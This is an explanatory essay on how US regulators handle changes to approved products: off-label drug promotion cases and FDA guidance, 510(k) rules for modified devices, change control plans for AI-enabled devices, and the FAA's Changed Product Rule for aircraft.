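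On appeal, the two men argued that jurors should not have considered truthful promotion at all. Lipez and two other judges rejected this argument in December 2023. They relied on *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*, a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court let prosecutors use a defendant's words to prove a racial motive for an assault. They also distinguished *Caronia*, because the Acclarent jury had seen evidence about the balloon's design and the company's internal plans, and the trial judge had told jurors not to convict on truthful statements alone. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

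The ruling still has critics. Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Facteau* (2023) stressed that the jury had found no false or misleading statements. The trial judge upheld the convictions but wrote that the regulatory scheme "needs to be rethought".

The Caronia and Facteau rulings are compatible. Prosecutors have a weak case, at least in New York, if their only evidence is a salesperson's truthful words, but if they have design records and internal emails, they can use the words as well. Such evidence may help them less with drugs than with devices. The pore size of Acclarent's device indicated its purpose, but a pill is usually the same whichever disease the doctor prescribes it for.

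### The 2025 guidance and Vanda's lawsuit

In January 2025 the FDA widened its safe harbour for communications about unapproved uses. *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) allows a company to send health professionals certain publications about these uses, including journal articles, clinical guidelines and textbooks, and to add its own summaries. If the company follows the guidance's recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication, on its own, as evidence of a new intended use.

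The studies must be scientifically sound. Well-designed observational studies and early-phase trials can qualify, so the standard is lower than for adding the use to the label. A company should stop sending an article if later research has refuted its conclusions. It should also disclose serious risks, conflicting studies and any authors it paid. The FDA cites two reviews, of 30 and 48 papers, which found that manufacturer-funded research tends to favour the manufacturer's product.

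The FDA also wants companies to keep this material apart from advertising, using separate web pages, emails and areas of a conference booth. Such separation may not prevent off-label promotion. At a 2008 conference, Acclarent divided its booth into US and international sides. Staff on the US side avoided discussing off-label uses, but sent surgeons who asked about Stratus to the international side, where other staff explained how to use it with the steroid.

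The guidance is not binding, and it has not fully taken effect. The FDA marked it "not for current implementation" while the White House budget office reviewed the information that companies would have to provide. The notice was still on the FDA's website in March 2026.

In April 2025, Vanda, together with a doctor and a patient, sued the FDA in Texas over one of the recommended disclosures. Vanda wanted to send doctors three peer-reviewed studies of Hetlioz for jet lag, with its own summaries. The FDA recommends that a company sending such material tell doctors that the agency has not approved the use, and that the drug's safety and effectiveness for that use have "not been established". Vanda believes its trials did establish them, and argued that the government was forcing it to state an opinion it rejects.

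Steptoe, which had represented Facteau on appeal, expected the FDA to reply that the disclaimer was only a recommendation and that the legality of Vanda's sales depended on the company's intent. Nobody disputes the half of the disclaimer that says the FDA has not approved the use. Vanda's objection is stronger against the other half, because whether the evidence establishes that a drug works is a scientific judgment. The FDA could avoid much of the problem by asking companies to attribute that judgment to the agency.

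The court never decided the point. On 1 October 2025 Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2025) announced that it would drop the suit as part of an agreement in which the FDA promised to review the jet-lag application again. The company dismissed the case that month, but by August 2026 it again had a free-speech case against the FDA in court.

### How common off-label use is, and what it does to patients

In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley and colleagues (2006) used a 2001 national survey of US doctors to study 160 common drugs. They checked whether the FDA had approved each drug for the diagnosis the doctor gave and, if not, how good the evidence for that use was. Off-label uses made up 21% of the total, or about 150 million a year, and 73% of them had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that doctors also prescribed for pain and psychiatric conditions,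 the off-label share was 83%.

These data are 25 years old, and labels and evidence have changed since. The study also counted prescriptions without tracking patients' outcomes.

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions at primary care clinics in Quebec between 2005 and 2010. Doctors at the clinics used an electronic system that stored the reason for each prescription and the outcome of treatment. Patients had 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 months of off-label use, compared with 12.5 for approved uses. After adjusting for differences between patients and drugs, the researchers estimated that the rate was 44% higher for off-label use.

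The rate was 54% higher for off-label uses without strong scientific support than for approved uses. For off-label uses with strong support, it was 10% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study was observational, so some of the gap could be due to doctors prescribing off-label to patients who are sicker or whose other treatments have already failed. It also measured harms but not benefits. Still, the pattern suggests that the label matters largely because it shows that someone has tested the use properly. When researchers have tested an off-label use this way, its risks look much like those of an approved one.

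### The case for off-label use, and the case against

Off-label prescribing is often good medicine. In a 2001 decision the Supreme Court called it "accepted and necessary", and for some diseases an off-label drug is the standard treatment. It matters most to patients whose disease has no approved drug, or who have tried all the approved ones without success. Trials can take years, and some will never happen. For instance, once a drug's patent has expired, its makers have little reason to pay for a trial that would help their competitors just as much.

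If 27% of off-label uses had strong support, as Radley's figures suggest, a strict ban on off-label use would have stopped about 40 million well-supported uses a year of the drugs in that study. Companies often know more about those uses than anyone else, which is the best argument for letting them talk to doctors.

The same figures imply that about 110 million uses a year have little or no support. Some of the patients will have had side effects without any benefit, or missed a treatment that would have worked. The FDA also notes that more than 95% of new drugs fail during development, often after promising early results. An existing drug may have better odds in a new use, since researchers already know a good deal about its safety, but early results can be misleading there too.

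Promoting a drug for an unapproved use also weakens a company's reason to run trials. A company that can already sell a drug for a new use has less to gain from a trial and could lose existing sales if the trial fails. Acclarent's two studies of the steroid use both stopped early, and the company went on selling Stratus to surgeons who mostly used it off-label.

These arguments are more compatible than the court battles suggest. Doctors need freedom to treat patients whom the label does not cover, but a use that becomes routine for large numbers of people needs a proper trial. The US system sets no level of off-label use above which a trial is required.

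### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s many doctors believed that drugs that steadied the heartbeat would help people survive after a heart attack. Survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs could suppress those beats. Doctors increasingly prescribed the drugs to patients with minor rhythm abnormalities, and published medical advice supported the practice, although no well-controlled trial had shown that it saved lives.

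The US National Institutes of Health tested the idea in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Researchers first gave each patient a drug to check whether it suppressed the extra beats, the response doctors were looking for. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded either to stay on the drug or to switch to a placebo.

Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The FDA cites the trial in its 2025 guidance and describes a two-and-a-half-fold increase in mortality.

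An individual doctor would have struggled to notice this. Some heart-attack survivors die whatever their treatment, so a doctor with a few dozen such patients could not have told an extra death or two from bad luck, and each patient's heart recording showed an improvement. Clinical judgment can work well when a patient's response shows whether a treatment is helping, but here the visible response was misleading, and only a large comparison could show that. The finding would matter just as much for patients whose prescriptions fell within the label, because the danger came from treating a wider group based on a surrogate measure.

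### Controlling the seller and controlling the use

Limits on what a company can say about a drug can slow the spread of an untested use, since doctors may never hear of it or may hear of it without a sales pitch. But doctors can still learn about the use from journals or colleagues.

The FDA has more direct tools for some products. It has restricted who may prescribe and dispense mifepristone, a drug used for abortion, although it has loosened those rules over time, as UNLV's *The FDA, Pharmaceutical Regulation, and the Constitution* notes. It can also restrict the sale or distribution of certain devices. These controls apply to the people who use a product as well as the company that sells it, but the FDA uses them for a minority of products. Doctors have challenged even the agency's advice. In 2023 a federal appeals court let doctors pursue a claim that the FDA had exceeded its authority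 by posting social media messages that discouraged people from taking ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for COVID-19.

Enforcement against sellers is also slow. Acclarent told the FDA in March 2010 that surgeons were mostly using Stratus off-label. The shipments that led to the convictions continued until May 2011, and a grand jury did not indict Facteau and Fabian until April 2015.

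## When a modified medical device needs a new clearance

The FDA cleared Acclarent's sinus balloon through the 510(k) procedure, in which a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ only if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the company's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

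Congress set up this system in 1976. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification Requirements; Class I Devices* (2001), the agency sorted most types of device then on the market into three classes. A company with a later device had to notify the FDA before selling it and supply enough information for the agency to judge equivalence. The highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, usually need premarket approval instead, which requires the company to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

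A company that changes a cleared device may need another 510(k) clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires the company to submit data showing that it "has considered what consequences and effects" the change or new use might have. This is much less demanding than the controlled trials that support a new drug indication, although the FDA can ask for clinical data when laboratory tests are not enough. By law, the agency may request only the minimum information it needs to decide on equivalence.

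### What triggers a new 510(k)

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a company must submit a new 510(k) before it makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or a major change in the device's intended use. The company cannot legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

A change can require a new clearance whether its effect on the device is good or bad. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) advises companies that they will probably need a new 510(k) for any change meant to significantly improve safety, such as one that reduces a known risk. Suppose a company thickens the wire in a stent, a small mesh tube that holds open a duct or blood vessel, so that the wire breaks less often. The FDA wants to review this change because the wire's thickness is critical to how the stent performs.

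While the FDA reviews a new safeguard, patients may have to keep using the older, riskier version of the device. The FDA makes some exceptions. A company that learns of a pressing danger can add a contraindication, a warning that certain patients should not use the device, and tell users at once while it submits the 510(k). It can usually revise ordinary warnings without a submission.

A company also cannot avoid review by adding a safeguard to offset a new danger. In one of the FDA's examples, customers complain that a fluid-heating device is slow, so the manufacturer fits a more powerful heater, which could cause worse burns. Without counting any protective measures, the risk of burns rises from "tolerable but undesirable" to "unacceptable". The company probably needs a new 510(k) even if extra safeguards bring the final risk back to an acceptable level. The safeguards can still help the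 device win clearance, but the FDA decides that after seeing the evidence.

As with drugs, growth in sales alone does not require a new clearance. But a company must consider the effect of telling each patient to use a device more often or for longer.

### How a company works through the decision

The FDA's 2017 guidance replaced a version from 1997. It is not binding, but it gives companies a series of questions to work through. In simplified form, for devices other than laboratory tests, they are:

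1. Does the company intend the change to significantly improve safety or effectiveness? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).
2. Does the change affect the label? Adding a disease or a distinct group of patients usually requires a new 510(k).
3. Does it alter how the device fundamentally works, for example by replacing mains power with a battery? This usually requires one too.
4. Could any other design change significantly affect how people use the device, create a new risk or significantly alter an existing one? Would the company need clinical data to check the design? Any "yes" points to a new 510(k).
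5. Does a new material touch the patient's body and bring a new biological risk? The company probably needs a new 510(k) unless it has already used the same material, made in the same way, in a similar device of its own.
6. Do the company's routine tests produce any surprises? If so, it has to reconsider.

If a company's risk assessment shows that a change to its device could significantly affect safety, the company must submit a 510(k), even if the modified device later passes every test.

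Two changes to a bile duct stent show how this works. In the first, the manufacturer adds a stent 2 mm wider than any in its cleared range. The company needs a new 510(k) because a wider stent is more likely to rupture the duct and is harder to put in place. In the second, the new width falls between sizes the FDA has already cleared. The earlier 510(k) showed that the smallest and largest stents carried the greatest risks, so one in the middle should be no worse. If routine tests confirm this, the company can record its reasoning and sell the new size without a new 510(k).

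A design change can also alter who uses a device without any change to the label. The FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that makes a urinary catheter so narrow that it no longer works in adults but would suit children. The new dimensions are evidence of the catheter's use, as the pores were for Acclarent's balloon. The company needs a new 510(k) because the FDA has not cleared the catheter for children.

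The FDA generally treats changes that widen use more strictly than changes that narrow it.

| Wider use: new 510(k) likely | Narrower use: new 510(k) unlikely |
|---|---|
| Relabelling a single-use device as reusable | Relabelling a reusable device as single-use |
| Moving from prescription to over-the-counter use | Moving from over-the-counter to prescription use |
| Adding a disease to the indications | Marketing the device for only two of three cleared indications |

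A device moved from hospitals into homes is also likely to need a new 510(k). Home users have less training and supervision, and their surroundings may be dirtier or contain electronics that interfere with the device. A device moved from an operating theatre to a hospital recovery room may not need one, since professionals supervise both.

#### Software changes

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) sets out separate questions for software. A company can usually document a change without a submission if its only purpose is to strengthen cybersecurity or to restore the device to its cleared specifications. For any other change, the company considers whether it creates a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards don't control, whether it adds or alters a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm, and whether it could significantly affect clinical performance.

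For example, a surgical robot might stop when its sensors' readings of an instrument's position differ by more than a set limit. If the manufacturer raises that limit to reduce false alarms, the instrument tip can move farther before the robot stops. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) even if it concludes from its own analysis that the extra movement is safe, because it has changed a safeguard against serious injury. For a security patch that affects nothing else, the manufacturer only has to keep a record in its files.

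### The manufacturer decides first

The manufacturer makes all these judgements before the FDA does. If it decides that a change needs no 510(k), it writes a note to file and can begin selling the changed device. The note should be signed, describe the change and the reason for it, compare the new version with the last one the FDA cleared, and explain the decision in more than a list of yes-or-no answers. The company does not have to send the note to the FDA first, but FDA investigators can ask to see it.

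Even when manufacturers submit nothing to the FDA, they must review, test and document design changes under its quality rules. The agency aligned these rules with an international standard in February 2026.

Leaving the first decision to the company makes sense because it knows the device best, and the FDA would be swamped if it had to review every new supplier or label layout. In the FDA's 2017 webinar *Final Guidances on "Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change"*, officials said they had chosen flexible guidance over a rigid list of changes, partly so that patients could get modified devices sooner.

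They also acknowledged that "significantly" and "major" are subjective and that people sometimes interpret them differently. This is a weakness when the company has a financial interest in the answer. A 510(k) takes time and money and may fail, while a note to file is quick and cheap and lets the company start sales immediately. The FDA may discover a wrong decision only through an inspection or after patients are harmed.

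### Small changes and long chains

A company could try to avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. The FDA therefore tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the one in their most recently cleared 510(k), even if they have sold several versions since. If a company lengthens a catheter by 3 mm a year for five years, it must assess the full 15 mm difference between the fifth version and the cleared catheter. When the cumulative effect is large enough, the company should submit a new 510(k) that also describes earlier changes of the kind its original submission would have covered.

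Once the changed device is cleared, the company judges its next changes against that version, and other companies can use it as a predicate. If each device can differ from its predicate by *d*, the *n*th device in a chain can differ from the first by up to (*n* − 1) × *d*, even though each device was close to its predicate.

The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government, criticised this system in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Its committee pointed out that nobody had systematically assessed the safety and effectiveness of the devices on sale in 1976, where later chains of equivalence began. Showing that a new device resembles an old one therefore doesn't establish that either is safe and effective. The committee recommended replacing the 510(k) process with one that assesses safety and effectiveness more directly and makes better use of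 evidence gathered after sale.

The committee did not conclude that cleared devices were generally unsafe, and the FDA kept the 510(k) process. Many cleared devices have long records of successful use, and a close copy of a well-understood device may not need a new trial. But a long record helps only if someone has collected it and the new device is similar in the relevant ways.

### The Olympus duodenoscope

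Olympus, a Japanese manufacturer, made a disputed decision about whether its redesigned duodenoscope needed a new clearance. A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth into the top of the small intestine, often to treat blocked bile ducts. A small lever at its tip, the elevator, helps them steer instruments. In earlier Olympus models, the wire that moved the elevator ran through an open channel that hospital staff had to clean. In the TJF-Q180V, Olympus sealed the channel to keep fluid and tissue out.

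Olympus decided that the redesign did not require a new 510(k) and began selling the device in the United States in 2010. The FDA later disagreed, and Olympus submitted a 510(k) in 2014. The agency let hospitals keep using the device during its review because it feared a shortage of duodenoscopes for urgently needed procedures.

By then, hospitals had begun to report outbreaks of antibiotic-resistant infections. In early 2015, Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that seven patients had caught such infections after procedures with duodenoscopes, and that two had died. *Preventable Tragedies* (2016), a report by Patty Murray's Senate staff, linked duodenoscopes with sealed channels to at least 25 outbreaks and 250 infected patients worldwide between 2012 and early 2015. These totals include cases linked to other manufacturers' devices.

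In January 2016 the FDA cleared a modified TJF-Q180V with a tighter seal, and Olympus recalled the existing devices to replace their elevator mechanisms. In 2018 an Olympus subsidiary pleaded guilty to failing to file required reports about infections and agreed to pay $85 million, but the criminal case did not concern the missing 510(k).

An earlier review might not have prevented the outbreaks. Duodenoscopes are hard to clean, bacteria can survive around the elevator even when staff follow the instructions, and FDA reviewers might have accepted the sealed design. But a 510(k) would have let them ask Olympus for evidence that the seal worked and that hospitals could clean the redesigned tip. Because Olympus decided not to file one, hospitals could buy the device without anyone outside the company having reviewed those questions.

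The later guidance leaves less room for such a decision. In 2017 the FDA warned that a new cleaning procedure is likely to be a significant change for devices, such as duodenoscopes, that have a high risk of spreading infection when hospitals clean them poorly.

### Changes to heart implants

Changes also accumulate in devices that need premarket approval. To modify one, a company files a supplement to the original approval, and the type of supplement depends on the change. In *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways, 1979-2012*, Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements for pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and similar devices, with a median of 50 supplements per original.

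Many of these supplements covered minor matters or manufacturing methods, but 37% involved a change to the device's design. The study also examined 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012 in a category for significant changes, and only 15 (23%) included new data from human patients.

The FDA should not necessarily have required human data for all 64. Laboratory tests can show whether a new battery lasts longer, and a trial would delay a useful improvement. Laboratory tests are less reliable for problems that appear only after years of movement inside the body. The Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, reached the US market in 2004 through a supplement, without a human trial. Its manufacturer, Medtronic, stopped selling it in 2007 because some wires were fracturing, which could cause painful, unnecessary shocks or prevent the defibrillator from delivering a needed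 shock.

### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

Companies may want to update AI-enabled devices far more often than pacemakers, since they can retrain the software whenever they collect new data. Requiring a separate submission for every significant update could delay improvements or discourage companies from making them. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the U.S. Code, a company needs no new submission for a change consistent with its authorised plan.

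FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI-enabled device into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company expects to make. The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and introduce them, including how it will manage data, retrain the software and measure performance. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will control the risks.

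Suppose a company sells software that helps doctors spot possible skin cancers in photographs. Its plan might let the company retrain the software on more images. The protocol could reserve a separate set of images for testing and specify how accurate a new version must be, overall and for patients with different skin tones. The impact assessment might address the risk that a version that finds more cancers also raises more false alarms. If an update failed the test, the company could not release it under the plan.

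The company could not use this plan to start selling the software directly to the public. The plan does not include that change, so the usual test would apply, and a move from prescription to over-the-counter use probably needs a new 510(k) under that test. The company also could not have written a new intended use into the plan. The law requires a cleared device to remain substantially equivalent to its predicate under the plan, and a device with a different intended use is not equivalent.

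The U.S. Code also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot win clearance for a weak product by promising to improve it later. It also bars companies from using a version changed under a plan as a predicate for another device. They must use the version that the FDA reviewed, so changes made under plans do not add links to a chain of equivalence.

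The FDA reissued its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The guidance applies to 510(k)s, premarket approvals and novel devices that have no predicate (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The agency had proposed a similar policy for medical devices in general in a 2024 draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, and it listed finishing that draft as a priority in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Other countries may also adopt such plans, since an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for them (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

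The FDA's priorities for the year starting October 2026 include final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life and draft advice on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Under a change control plan, the FDA approves the method for making and testing an update but does not review each result. The company runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed and whether it fits the plan. The company has less discretion than it does with a note to file, because the FDA has already agreed to the permitted changes and the standard they must meet. A plan works best when the company can describe the change precisely and measure its effects before release. The FDA can also require a plan to provide for notification if the device does not work as intended after a change.

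## How changed aircraft are certified

Aircraft designs can stay in production for decades, and the safety rules for new designs change many times during that time. When a manufacturer lengthens an airliner or gives it new engines, the regulator has to decide whether the new version must meet today's rules or can still follow the rules that applied to the original.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The design's certification basis is the set of airworthiness rules, with their dates, that it must meet. An aircraft derived from an old design can have a certification basis decades older than that of a new design, even if both aircraft are built on the same day.

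### New, amended and supplemental certificates

The current regulations, in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, classify design changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. The FAA can allow such a change before the company submits supporting data. For a major change, the company must submit data and show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules.

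Under section 21.19 of the federal aviation regulations, a company needs a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that it requires a "substantially complete investigation of compliance". For this kind of change, called a substantial change, the whole aircraft must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. For a smaller major change, the holder of the original certificate can apply for either an amended type certificate or a supplemental type certificate. Anyone else, such as a firm that converts used airliners, needs a supplemental type certificate.

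The FAA's advisory circular on changed aircraft, AC 21.101-1B, treats a change as substantial when most of the existing evidence no longer applies to the aircraft. Examples include moving the wing from the top of the fuselage to the bottom and replacing an all-metal airframe with a composite one.

Few changes require a new type certificate. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), written by an industry advisory committee, lists large changes that companies made without one. For example, the Cessna 560XL business jet gained up to 87% in weight or thrust over the original design, and its fuselage and wingspan grew by around 20%.

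### Section 21.101 step by step

Changes that fall short of substantial come under section 21.101. People often call this section and 21.19 together the Changed Product Rule. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The company identifies the change and every area it affects. A change can affect parts that nobody alters, as when a new wing puts different loads on the fuselage.
2. The FAA decides whether the change is significant, taking into account all previous relevant design changes.
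3. If the change is significant, it and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. If it is not, the company can usually apply earlier rules, but none older than those in the existing certificate.
4. Even for a significant change, the company can use an earlier rule in some areas. The FAA must find that the change does not affect the area, that today's rule would not contribute materially to safety there, or that complying with it would be impractical.
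5. If today's rules do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration, meaning its basic layout, or its principles of construction, as when a metal wing becomes a composite one. A change is also automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

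The test of assumptions covers many expansions of an aircraft's operating scope. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) quotes the circular's examples, which include pressurising an unpressurised fuselage and operating a land-based aeroplane from water. Building more aircraft does not count. When the FAA adopted the present system, it wrote in the Federal Register (2000) that it considers "the level of safety, not the quantity of production items".

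The circular also treats an increase in thrust of more than 10% as significant. If a company raises an aircraft's thrust by 8% three times, each increase is below the threshold, but together they add about 26%. The FAA has to consider previous relevant changes, so the company should not be able to avoid a finding of significance by making the increase in stages.

A company cannot lock in old rules by applying early, because an application to change a large transport aircraft lasts five years and most others last three. If the project overruns, the company must choose a later application date and meet the rules in force on that date. In the committee's example, a company applies in February 2023 and expects approval in December 2027. When approval slips to December 2029, the company moves its application date to February 2025 and has to deal with four newer sets of amendments.

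### Converting an airliner to carry cargo

The circular's tables show how these steps apply when a company turns a passenger aircraft into a freighter. The new floor has to carry quite different loads, and the conversion redistributes forces inside the aircraft and changes its systems and cabin safety requirements. The circular lists the conversion as changing the general configuration and the assumptions used for certification, but not the principles of construction. The conversion is therefore significant, but the circular does not class it as substantial, so the company can seek an amended or supplemental certificate.

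The company next has to work out which areas of the aircraft the conversion affects. These include the new floor and any new cargo door. They also include the structure around the door, even if the company doesn't modify it, because it now carries different loads. By default, all these areas must meet today's rules. If the company can show that the conversion doesn't affect another area, perhaps the cockpit windows, that area can stay under its old rules.

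If one of today's rules would force the company to rebuild a large section of fuselage for a small gain in safety, the company could ask for an exception, but it would have to justify to the FAA why the rebuild is impractical. The original aircraft's good safety record as a passenger plane would not be enough, since it may be a poor guide to how the structure will behave with heavy cargo.

The circular classifies a redesigned floor as significant when it is part of a cargo conversion, but not by itself. The same redesign can therefore fall under old or new rules, depending on how the aircraft will be used.

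### Why the FAA changed the rules in 2000

Until the early 1940s, a company needed a new type certificate even to offer an aircraft with a different engine. This was a minor burden because the safety rules changed slowly. Once technology and the rules began to move faster, the FAA's predecessor required a new certificate only for extensive changes.

Manufacturers developed old designs through long series of amendments. Each version differed little from the one before, but the latest could be very different from the original without having to meet many recent standards. By 2000, some aircraft in production had evolved from models that the FAA first certified 25 years earlier. Medical devices can also change substantially through a series of small modifications.

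The FAA wanted an aircraft that had become essentially new through a series of changes to be about as safe as a comparable new design. It did not call these aircraft unsafe, and it said that in practice they had features that met the intent of most current standards. Other countries were also concerned that changed aircraft had an unfair commercial advantage over new ones.

Under the old system, a company could choose the rules in its existing certificate, and the FAA had to show that they were inadequate before it could demand newer ones. The 2000 rule reversed the burden for most aircraft, so the company now starts with the current rules and has to justify any exception. For small aircraft, such as aeroplanes of 6,000 pounds or less, the company still starts with the rules in its existing certificate, and the FAA has to find a reason to apply later ones.

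The 2000 text required a company to show that the "changed product" complied. The FAA narrowed this in 2012, and the eCFR text now requires a company to show compliance only for "the change and areas affected by the change". This probably made little practical difference, because the 2000 version already had an exception for unaffected areas. But the company no longer has to start with the whole aircraft and justify excluding the areas that the change doesn't affect.

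### The argument over exceptions

The best reason for exceptions is that having to meet new rules can discourage safety improvements. A company that wants to make an old helicopter's fuel tanks less likely to burst in a crash might abandon the change if it also had to bring the surrounding structure up to current standards. The circular avoids this by treating such an improvement as not significant, so the company can make it without meeting every current rule.

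The FAA received more than 90 comments on its original proposal, and over half focused on small aircraft or supplemental certificates. The Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents private owners and builders, warned that the proposal would "block safety improvements in general aviation aircraft". The FAA did not agree that the rule would deter improvements, but it still gave small aircraft the less strict starting point.

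The FAA also thought that redesigning a part with a good record could make an aircraft less safe, because a new design can have unforeseen problems. It saw little sense in changing a well-understood design just to meet a newer standard, unless the standard addressed a fault in that design or the aircraft's past service was not relevant.

However, a good safety record can be weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a later rule guards against a fault that destroys one aircraft every 10 million flying hours. A model with the fault that has flown 5 million hours has about a 61% chance of never having had such an accident. In 2000, one commenter raised this problem and also feared that older versions would get credit for the safety record of newer ones that met the later rule. The FAA replied that it would judge each version on its own relevant service history. That answers the second concern,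 but a version with few flying hours could still look safer than it is.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority objected more broadly that a changed aircraft should not be able to use "outdated safety standards indefinitely" just because it was not a new design. It wanted the latest standards to apply eventually, even to areas that a change did not affect. Another commenter proposed reviewing such exceptions every ten years. The FAA rejected periodic reviews because each exception was based on the change not having affected that area.

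The FAA's reply is consistent with the rule but does not solve the problem. The agency can issue separate, retroactive rules that require older aircraft to meet a new standard, and it has done so when it thought the benefit across the fleet justified the cost. But a standard worth including in a new design may not be worth the cost of refitting thousands of aircraft already in service. Manufacturers can then keep building an old design for decades without meeting that standard. The Changed Product Rule can also give them a reason to leave an old design alone, because under that rule the newer standards apply only if the design changes.

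### The committee's test for a substantial change

Congress ordered a review of the rules in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an updated version of a much older design. A working group of aviation authorities from several countries made recommendations, and in April 2024 the FAA set up the industry advisory committee to develop them. The committee delivered its main report in December 2024 and an addendum in July 2026.

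The committee thought the existing examples of substantial changes were incomplete and had led to inconsistent decisions. It proposed classifying a change to a large transport aircraft as substantial if the change meets at least three of five criteria.

| Criterion | What would count |
|---|---|
| Main layout or construction | For example, moving from a low wing to a high one |
| Airframe and structure | For example, changing fuselage length by more than 40% or wing area by more than 30% |
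| Systems | Accumulated changes that extensively affect the aircraft's overall architecture or how the crew interacts with it |
| Engines | A different principle of propulsion or operation |
| Thrust or maximum take-off weight | A change of more than 45% |

The committee rejected a single numerical limit because aircraft vary widely in how far they can grow before most of the old evidence stops applying. Its approach is easier to apply consistently than the present wording, but very large changes could still pass. For example, the Cessna's 87% increase would by itself meet only one criterion. The committee also proposed exceptions for some extensive changes, and its members wanted to protect projects already under way.

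The addendum would define a substantial change as one that requires a company to re-establish nearly all of its compliance data. The authorities had described a slightly different test, based on how much of the aircraft needed a fresh evaluation, even if the company could reuse old data to pass it. Fewer changes are likely to qualify as substantial under the committee's wording, because a company with reusable data would have a stronger case for keeping its certificate.

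#### What to compare the new version with

A test for accumulated change needs a fixed starting point, as it does for medical devices. The authorities therefore proposed a "reference type design", a version in which the whole aircraft had met one dated set of rules without exceptions. The FAA would compare later versions with this design when deciding whether they needed a new type certificate.

The committee generally opposed a separate reference design and said in 2024 that the authorities' approach would discourage manufacturers from updating their aircraft. By 2026 it had accepted a compromise under which a company could establish a newer reference design by showing that the whole aircraft met one set of rules, but could use the rules from its original application date even if the project overran. Companies would have a reason to bring the whole aircraft up to a more recent standard because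 doing so would reset the comparison.

### What counts as significant

The committee first tried to clarify "significant" in its 2024 report, which proposed that only a change that made an aircraft distinct from its predecessor should count as a "product level change", the kind that can be significant. In August 2025 the authorities called this definition complex and imprecise. They worried that it would make decisions more subjective and could reduce the number of changes that regulators found significant.

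The committee replaced the definition of a product level change with a shorter one, which covers any change that affects the aircraft's key characteristics, including its layout, materials, systems, operating limits and crew requirements. Regulators would then decide separately whether the change was significant, taking into account all previous relevant changes to the baseline aircraft.

This addresses the authorities' main complaint, but another proposed definition could have a similar effect. Under the committee's proposal, the original assumptions would stop being valid only when a change creates or alters hazards so much that the company can no longer show compliance by its original methods. The present circular describes the assumptions more broadly, as the evaluations and decisions behind the original approval. The committee said some people saw the present definition as a "wild card"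 for calling changes significant. The narrower definition would be more predictable, but a change that altered an important hazard might not be called significant if the company could still test for that hazard by its original methods.

The two groups also disagreed about whether a new safety rule could make a change significant. The authorities gave the example of a new wing on an aircraft certified before the FAA tightened its fuel-tank rules. They thought the new rules could show that the original assumptions were out of date. The committee wanted to judge the design change alone. It found no past case in which a later rule had made a change significant, and argued that allowing this would be unpredictable and could bring in every other current rule for the affected area. It proposed instead that the FAA refuse to accept earlier rules that are inadequate for the change. The FAA could then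 apply the relevant rule without all the others, as long as its officials notice the inadequacy.

The committee had tried to limit affected areas partly by what was practical, but the authorities wanted a company to trace all the effects of a change first and ask for exceptions afterwards. The committee conceded, and the addendum adopts that order. In its example, a company fits a new wing and measures strain along the fuselage until it reaches a point where the loads are the same as before. If the company does not investigate an area, or the results are unclear, the area counts as affected.

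### Public comment on exceptions

Exceptions for impracticality deserve particular scrutiny because the FAA considers them only when meeting today's rule would make the aircraft materially safer. The agency must then decide whether the extra safety is worth the cost and effort. In 2024, Congress told the FAA to propose a rule requiring public notice and comment before it grants such an exception.

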